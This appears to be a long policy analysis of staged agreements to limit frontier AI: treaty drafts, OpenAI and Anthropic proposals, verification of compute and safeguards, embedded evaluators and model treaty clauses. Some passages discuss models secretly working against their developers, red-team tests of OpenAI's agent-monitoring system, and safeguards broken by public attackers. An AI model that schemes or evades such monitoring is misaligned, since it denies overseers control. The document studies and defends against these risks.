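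The plan brings China in last, and Amodei also supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that the state newspaper China Daily called the American companies' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". China has not proposed placing monitors inside companies, and relies on developers' legal duties, official standards and outside testing. MIRI's sequence avoids excluding China by involving the American and Chinese governments from the first stage, but it then needs their agreement for everything.

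Chinese official opinion on the danger of AI may be shifting. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of self-improvement, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view, not a change of policy.

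### OpenAI's blueprint for federal law

OpenAI's proposal of 2 June 2026 is also staged, though less explicitly. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal testing centre, and then require the most capable models to be evaluated there before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy institute. She concluded that its apparent list of duties is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

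Evaluations, audits and comparable reports all need methods that do not exist yet. The blueprint covers the risks of losing control of AI and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, but there is no accepted way to measure either. CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. As a discouraging precedent, Khan cites the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

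These tasks are slow, but OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would be quick. One of those laws, California's SB 53, is already in force. If the override came before CAISI had working methods, companies would face neither the state rules nor the federal ones. The blueprint does say that CAISI should take on duties gradually and that evaluations should become mandatory only once it has enough expertise and capacity. It also places the override after the federal framework is "in place", but that could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that the system works, so a staged law should specify which.

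Khan's other main criticism is that CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not stop its release, and that if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI could finish eight evaluations in a quarter and companies submitted eleven, three models could be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, or funding it well enough to meet its deadlines. She contrasts the blueprint with a framework that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

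OpenAI's approach protects companies from an official who might delay a useful product for months, and the blueprint preserves some liability for severe harm. Those protections make sense for ordinary products but are much weaker for a catastrophe, because no court can undo one.

### When a limit should loosen

Most proposals focus on bringing limits into force, and few explain how the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined this question for an agreement that caps training compute. None of the treaties he surveyed, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, set out criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose. They mainly describe how a country can withdraw.

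Finke graded the accuracy of seven kinds of conditions for raising the cap, meaning how well each kind tracks whether the risks have fallen.

| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
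| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| A condition specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, but they reflect a real trade-off. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. An absence of incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because models below a cap may behave well when larger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

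Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy, but a test for it is hard to find. He describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that loosened its cap after the first trial would have relied on a safeguard that the public then broke. Finke also considers requiring mathematical proof that a system is safe, or a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, but he recommends no particular test.

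He would instead postpone the choice while keeping the cap in force. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The 1985 ozone convention also started with research, but it set no binding limits in the meantime.

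Keeping the cap in force for five years gives researchers time to learn what a good condition would look like, but it does not force anyone to accept one. A government that wants to resume development can reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire, and its developers can spend the last year preparing. Finke mentions the danger of such preparation when he discusses fixed time limits. One remedy he offers is to let a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions, though any major power outside that group would probably object.

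The cap would also weaken over those five years as training methods improved. Even with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a training run at the cap would by the end achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much compute at the start. So the new organisation would have to write its conditions for models much stronger than those that existed when it began work.

Finke and MIRI disagree sharply on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a large AI data centre in as little as four months, so with a longer notice period, signatories might still be bound by the cap when their new rival started training. MIRI's proposal would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or make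 them unusable. That makes sense if any race to superintelligence is likely to end in disaster, because nobody would gain from being free to join one. A government that fears losing to a rival more than it fears the technology would probably refuse MIRI's terms.

### Fixed lines, moving levels and the cost of waiting

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong prefers levels of response that change with circumstances to a single fixed line. This makes practical sense, since a fixed number goes out of date as methods improve, and a line drawn around today's dangers may miss a new one. The AI Futures Project's computing shares are partly flexible in this way, since the government would adjust them as it measured what models could do. But someone has to decide when to change the level, and two rival governments may disagree each time. Developers also need to know the requirements early enough to build for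 them, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. A workable compromise might be to set a minimum response in advance and let the parties agree on stricter ones.

Staging assumes that governments will still be able to act when the later stages arrive. Barnett disputes this in *The Closing Window*. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers six more difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them, and the other four reversible.

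His argument is strongest for a dangerous model that already exists. Developers save many copies of a model during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every group of chips able to run it, including small ones. A trigger that requires proof of danger therefore comes too late to prevent the training run, which is the easiest form of control.

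Barnett adds that there is no reliable way to tell when the last moment to act has come. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict before a model is trained what it will be able to do. This is a problem for MIRI's own six stages, because the first two don't limit training. If governments spent five years on declarations and reports, the cap they were preparing might no longer work by the time they agreed on it.

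Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its treaty, so his paper is not independent support for it. The argument from uncertainty cannot by itself show that governments should impose a cap now, because the lack of a clear deadline is equally true every year. It better supports the measures he recommends, which cost little and keep the choice open: tracking chips, keeping chip production in few places, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to rival governments. A government that doubts it will ever want a cap still has reason to begin tracking chips, because tracking would be much harder after they had spread.

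## How can outsiders check that a stage has been reached?

Most staged plans need an outsider to confirm that a company or country has completed one stage before the next begins. Nobody can inspect a goal as broad as "AI stays under human control", so negotiators first have to turn it into claims that an outsider could find true or false.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two governments could make such checks. The paper has American, Chinese and other authors. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, that roughly correspond to methods in earlier work. Oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors and auditors. Proof relies on technical evidence that a computation ran as claimed. For example, Lawfare explained that one government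 can run agreed code on its private data and convince another that the result is correct without revealing the data. Infrastructure means building checks into chips and data centres or adding them later. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

A planned assessment at OpenAI breaks a broad question into claims that outsiders can look for evidence against. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. But all four could be true of a model that helps someone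 make a weapon, so they would support only part of a final standard of safety.

Staged agreements may depend on five kinds of claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Who could gather it | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed below a compute limit | Chip counts, activity logs, power readings, reruns of part of the work | Inspectors with monitoring equipment | Counting declared chips is possible now; much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
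| A model scores below a limit | Tests on the model itself | Specialist evaluators | In use, by invitation |
| A company spends a set share of compute on safety | Records of computing jobs and a judgement about each project | Auditors who understand the research | Only proposed |
| A safeguard works | Attempts to defeat it | Outside testers with internal access | In trial |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A written argument and the evidence behind it | Reviewers who can see confidential records | In use at a few companies, without an agreed standard |

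### Compute totals

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors checking a compute total have to confirm both that a developer used its declared chips as it claims and that nobody is using undeclared ones.

Inspectors need equipment as well as access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that a person standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is calculating. Useful evidence could come from logs from the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and power meters. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

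Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100 chips running at the speed MIRI assumed in its draft treaty. In 30 days they can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer's declared work adds up to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the unexplained 1.1 × 10²⁴ is enough for a run above MIRI's cap. Power readings could help show whether the chips were idle for the rest of the month.

Recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can support credible claims about it, though only at a limited scale and for less sensitive work. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also thought robust verification possible, but warned that parties could probably get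 around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the field as having emerged only recently.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Epoch AI used public documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. It could also trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but ownership records do not necessarily show where a chip is.

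Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI wants to monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so satellites alone could not enforce a cap at that level.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first if the compute needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known facilities should remain workable for longer, because inspectors check each chip there and can shut the site down as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible today, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-speed memory they use. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for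 hidden chips only when the agreement began.

### Capability scores and safety shares

To verify a capability score, evaluators have to test the model the developer actually uses, under conditions fixed in advance, because scoring rules can change the result by a large factor. METR and others already do this when companies invite them. Rival governments would also want proof that the developer had not submitted a different model. That proof requires much the same equipment as a compute check, and the equipment is unfinished.

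Government testers may lack the authority or skill to check that a stage has been reached. The technology analyst Poe Zhao said in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms. But the rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role during development. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* noted that some Chinese agencies lack the technical capacity for such work. Many of the country's best experts are at private institutes, which cannot require companies to provide access to their most advanced models.

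Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An agreement that requires tests only at release would also leave those earlier stages untested.

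*Position* (2026) objects more broadly that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that rules now require, and it calls for evidence from inside the model as well. This objection applies more to the conclusions drawn from a score than to the score itself. Evaluators can confirm that a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, but they cannot infer from that what it would do in a situation unlike any of the tasks.

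A minimum share of compute for safety research is even harder to verify. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make the similar suggestion that once automated research passes a threshold, companies should move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Records could show how many compute hours each project used, but someone would still have to decide which projects count as safety research.

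Suppose a company must spend 25% of its compute on safety and reports exactly that. One auditor counts all the reported projects as safety work. Another thinks a fifth of the reported compute went to projects that mainly make the model more capable, which would put the share at 20%. Both accept the company's records, but they disagree about whether it complied. Publishing the research, as the AI Futures Project proposed, would let more people judge the projects but would not by itself settle how to classify them. Nobody appears to have tried such a check on a real company.

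Limits on what people may research pose a similar difficulty, because inspectors have to look at ideas and code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores methods for checking these limits and acknowledges that people could misuse them.

### Safeguards and acceptable risk

The most direct way to check a safeguard is to attack it. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting the safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

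The researchers confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring system and tested its results. An agreement would also need someone to check the repairs and repeat the test whenever the system changed. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit.

Failing to break a safeguard is weaker evidence than breaking one. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1%. But a safeguard that fails once in 200 attempts on average would still survive 300 attempts about 22% of the time, and someone who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly get through. Real attackers may also use methods the testers did not think of, and no number of similar tests would reveal those.

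Deciding whether a level of risk is acceptable requires a judgement about many such results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material that METR used to review Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research. METR had a version of the report that included five passages hidden from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can use this material to find missing evidence and weak reasoning, but they have no instrument that measures the risk itself.

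Experience corrects estimates of catastrophic risk only slowly. If a company's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, the company still has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one. A year without a catastrophe therefore could not show whether an assessor who had estimated 0.1% a month was right, and two careful reviewers could disagree by a factor of ten for years.

### Why the early stages are easier to check

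An inspector can finish counting 5,000 chips in a declared building, and a colleague can repeat the count. If they miss 50 chips, the count is off by 1%. Inspectors under the older arms treaties mostly had tasks of this kind. Judging that a model is safe, however, means ruling out severe harm across all its users and uses, including uses nobody has imagined, and one counterexample can overturn the judgment.

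Baker and colleagues note that even if governments verified a compute total or a test score perfectly, they would need a separate analysis to find out whether the rule reduces the danger.

The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that what governments can verify will largely determine which rules they negotiate. That makes sense for a first stage, because a rule that nobody can check may only create suspicion. It also means inspection money will tend to go to whatever is easiest to count. Some of that money would still help later. Records of how much compute a developer used can also identify which model it trained, so evaluators would at least know they were testing the right one.

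### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and an internal team should ensure that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that managers fix any problems.

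The accord contains no numerical standard. The National Law Review observed that it also sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor. Companies need not publish the results. The wording is also loose, since the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the firmer word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly about standards. Its author had worked on agreements for the American committee that reviews foreign investment, and the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

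The accord requires the auditor to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. This goes further than checking that a procedure exists. For example, an auditor could stage misbehaviour to see whether the monitoring catches it. But the company decides what each control is intended to do, so a monitor designed to catch only half of all serious incidents would meet the standard if it caught half.

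The signatories accept that turning these steps into law may make sense. A draft federal bill from June would let CAISI license independent organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the draft favourably, but Fathom has spent two years developing this model of oversight.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

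In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun to receive access like an employee's. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly question what Anthropic removes.

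METR does test results. For example, it measured faster capability growth at Anthropic. The other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule is reasonable because an evaluator with other business at the company could lose a larger contract by reporting bad news.

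OpenAI is further behind. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's plan for employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo will send six people for four months but had not said when they would start. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

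These assessments also check more than procedures, but within narrow limits. Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal or a refusal to confirm something affects its conclusions.

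Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access did not match the pledge.

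### State laws

Under California's SB 53, companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can then verify the claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This should give California more information than it had before, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

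The state can most easily check whether a company has published a framework. Testing whether the framework's safeguards work takes technical staff and access to models, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The state also has to decide how to sort incident reports and how detailed frameworks must be, since a company could comply with a vague framework and still reveal little about its models.

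Courts offer another way to examine results. California sued OpenAI in mid-November, and the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, among others. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. A trial could bring out internal documents and sworn testimony about whether the safeguards worked, but the attack at the centre of the case happened four months before the suit.

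Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with audits due to begin in 2028. If auditors only confirm that staff ran every test in the company's framework, a company with weak tests could pass. Auditors would learn more by repeating some of the tests and trying to defeat the safeguards themselves. They will also need methods that work on much stronger models than today's. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported, they would grow about twelvefold between late November 2026 and the start of 2028.

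## How can an agreement keep its interim targets tied to the final standard?

A good inspection shows whether a party has met a target, but the target may have little to do with the final standard. Negotiators largely determine how closely the two are tied when they write the agreement. The invented pact between Northland and Southland is a useful test case because its text had so little detail. Article 1 capped training runs at X for three years, and Article 2 then allowed larger models that "will remain under reliable human control". Six more clauses would probably have changed the outcome.

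### Define the final standard, or name who will

Several recent proposals set an interim target but no final standard. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asked companies to devote a quarter of their computing to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index (GPT-6 Astra scores 169), and more after that. ptd took the 25% from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. The figure is concrete, but it does not specify what the computing should achieve, so a company could reach 25% without making its models any safer.

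Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to a full design on 22 November when he proposed that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it. They might, for example, have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But he did not specify the limit or a start date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

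In the invented pact, a definition clause could read:

> "Reliable human control" means that a model passes the control test in Annex A. A panel of three experts from each country and a neutral chair must complete Annex A by majority vote within 12 months. If the panel is late, X falls by two-thirds a year until Annex A is complete.

The falling cap would offset a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, so models would not grow steadily more capable if the annex were late.

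There is a good precedent for leaving detail to a later document. Scher and colleagues, who also rely on annexes, point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle inspection rules with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The risk is that nobody writes the annex, so the clause needs to specify who will write it, by when, and what applies if they don't.

If Southland is content with the models it has, the clause still allows its experts to reject every proposed test and let the cap apply to both countries. A majority vote makes this harder, but it gives a neutral chair the deciding vote, which many governments would refuse to accept on a question of national security.

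### Test readiness along the way

Even with a clear definition, the parties may lack the means to meet the standard. A milestone clause would reveal this early:

> By month 18, inspectors must find at least nine of ten small training runs that a joint team has hidden in each country's data centres. By month 24, each country must pass the control test with a model trained on at least a tenth of X.

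The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar requirement for destruction plants, and it exposed Russia's problem eight years before the final deadline.

Negotiators can set the interim dates by working backwards from the slowest task. For example, the final standard might rely on chips that inspectors can monitor remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a secure design would take two to five years. Building it into new chips might take four more, though they hope that refitting existing chips would take only one or two. The total could therefore be three to nine years. If the standard applies from year eight and refitting takes two years, the parties need a working design by year six. A milestone in year three or four would show whether they are on schedule.

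Milestones can also give states time to cheat. Scher and colleagues consider a staged declaration of chips, in which governments would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would let inspectors build capacity, but it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips in secret sites. Milestones therefore suit things that parties have to build, such as tests and laboratories, better than things they could hide. For chips, an agreement may do better to require one early declaration of everything and phase in only the inspections.

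### Keep the stricter limit until evidence supports the looser one

The original pact ended its cap on a date, whether or not anyone could control a larger model. A different default would reverse this:

> The cap has no end date. A country may let its developers exceed the cap, by no more than threefold at a time, only after inspectors from both countries confirm that its largest model has passed the control test. If the inspectors disagree, the cap stays.

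MIRI's draft treaty uses this kind of default. If inspectors cannot track a chip factory's output, production stops until they can. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and a developer can lose permission solely for withholding its data. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, likewise want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" instead of leaving regulators to prove danger.

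Dario Amodei's plan for American law contains both kinds of default. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If the agency was short of staff and did nothing, the wait would end without anyone having shown that the model was safe. Amodei's stricter default would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards had improved to match. He leaves the thresholds to the agency and proposes no values.

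Anthropic is applying a version of this to itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. The restart therefore depends on security progress as well as a date, but Anthropic alone judges that progress. It also describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

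A strict default gives power to whoever can withhold approval. Northland's inspectors could refuse to confirm a good result to hold back a competitor. The pact could require them to give reasons within 60 days and send disputes to the panel, though the outcome would then depend heavily on the neutral chair.

### Use several measures, and say who bears the doubt

Pachocki wants to base his limit partly on perplexity. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, such as a word or part of one. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

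The difficulty is that companies divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 910 on the logarithmic scale. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,625:

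910 ÷ 1,300 = 0.70

910 ÷ 1,625 = 0.56

A limit at 0.68 would stop the second model and allow the first, even though the two are equally good. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the parties would still have to agree on a test passage that neither developer had trained on. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity.

Good measures to use alongside training compute are hard to find. Scholefield and colleagues looked at those that researchers have suggested. A model's parameter count rises with compute, so it adds little information. There is no standard measure of training data quality, and a model's design is hard to quantify. Capability tests are probably the best complement to compute, despite their faults.

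The rule for combining measures matters as much as the choice of measures. Suppose three independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of safe models and miss 10% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test can stop a model | 14% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | About 0.01% | 27% |

If the harm could be catastrophic, the first rule is clearly better, but it stops about one safe model in seven. Real tests also tend to share blind spots, so the first rule would miss more dangerous models than the table suggests. The pact could use this wording:

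> A model exceeds the limit if any listed measure, or the upper end of that measure's 95% interval, places it above the limit. The panel must replace at least half of the test tasks each year and keep the new ones secret until use.

Any doubt would count against developers, who would also have to accept verdicts from tests they had not seen. A government that distrusts the panel may find that intolerable. Making some tests convincing to people outside the field might help. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests imagining evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help, and designing practical tests from there.

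### Decide how the numbers can change

Any compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Three existing or proposed procedures for changing such a threshold differ mainly in who has to agree to the change.

| Text | Who can change the compute figure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | A technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change | At any time; general review every three years |
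| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects | When technical progress makes it necessary |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Advice due every year, from January 2027 |

MIRI's draft allows the fastest change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the American-Chinese Executive Council approves it. If a new method made training runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous and the head lowered the cap from 10²⁴ in response, either country could restore the old cap a month later by withholding its consent. The drafters could fix this by requiring consensus to reverse an emergency reduction rather than to keep it. Scher and colleagues think the three-year reviews may have to become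 more frequent.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without a new law. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also apply the duties for models above the threshold to a model below it with equivalent capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. These exceptions make it less urgent to get the number exactly right.

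Scholefield and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency similar power to revise the threshold. Under SB 53, which passed a year later, officials can only recommend new definitions, and legislators must amend the law to adopt them. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but a change could take a year or more. The delay matters less in California than it would in a treaty with a cap, because the number in SB 53 is only a trigger.

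Proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from yearly revisions to one every couple of months. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a fixed cap would drift by a factor of 27 over three years, 3 over one year and about 1.2 over two months. Very frequent changes have their own cost, since a training run can last for months and might start within the limit and finish above it. The pact could compromise:

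> The panel reviews X every six months. It may lower X by majority vote, but raising X, even to reverse a reduction, requires both governments' consent. Except in an emergency, a new figure applies only to runs that start after the panel announces it.

This makes it easier to tighten the cap than to loosen it. If the panel is too cautious, either government can block a correction, perhaps because it expects to gain from its rival's inconvenience.

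### Fix the consequences in advance

Recent pledges do not specify what happens to a party that falls behind. In November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a pledge in Paris to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The White House accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's words, quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

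MIRI's draft has detailed consequences, but they mainly suit a secret superintelligence project. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused from the decision, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Each could still act alone against the other on credible evidence. A government that is merely late with a testing laboratory needs a milder and more predictable response:

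> A country that misses a milestone must publish a repair plan within 30 days. It may take one six-month extension, during which its cap is half of X. If it fails again, the lower cap stays until it passes. The other country must offer its test methods and help train inspectors.

The lower cap can continue as long as necessary. This avoids what happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members had to tolerate a breach once the treaty allowed no further extension. The offer of help is modeled on the Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries.

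The halved cap also punishes a country that tries hard and fails, which may tempt it to hide the failure. The penalty for faking a result therefore has to be considerably larger than the penalty for missing a milestone. Giving help is also risky, because a rival can use methods for testing a model's weaknesses to improve its own models, or to pass the test without improving them.

### The pact before and after

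| Question | Original pact | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What is "reliable human control"? | No definition | Passing a control test that a named panel must write by month 12 |
| What must a country do before it exceeds X? | Stay below X for three years | Pass the inspection trial, then the control test on a smaller model and on its largest one |
| When does the cap loosen? | On a fixed date | When both sides' inspectors confirm the result, and then only threefold |
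| Who bears doubt about a measurement? | Not covered | The developer |
| Who can change X? | Not covered | The panel can lower it; both governments must agree to raise it |
| What follows a missed stage? | Nothing | A repair plan, one extension, a lower cap and an offer of help |

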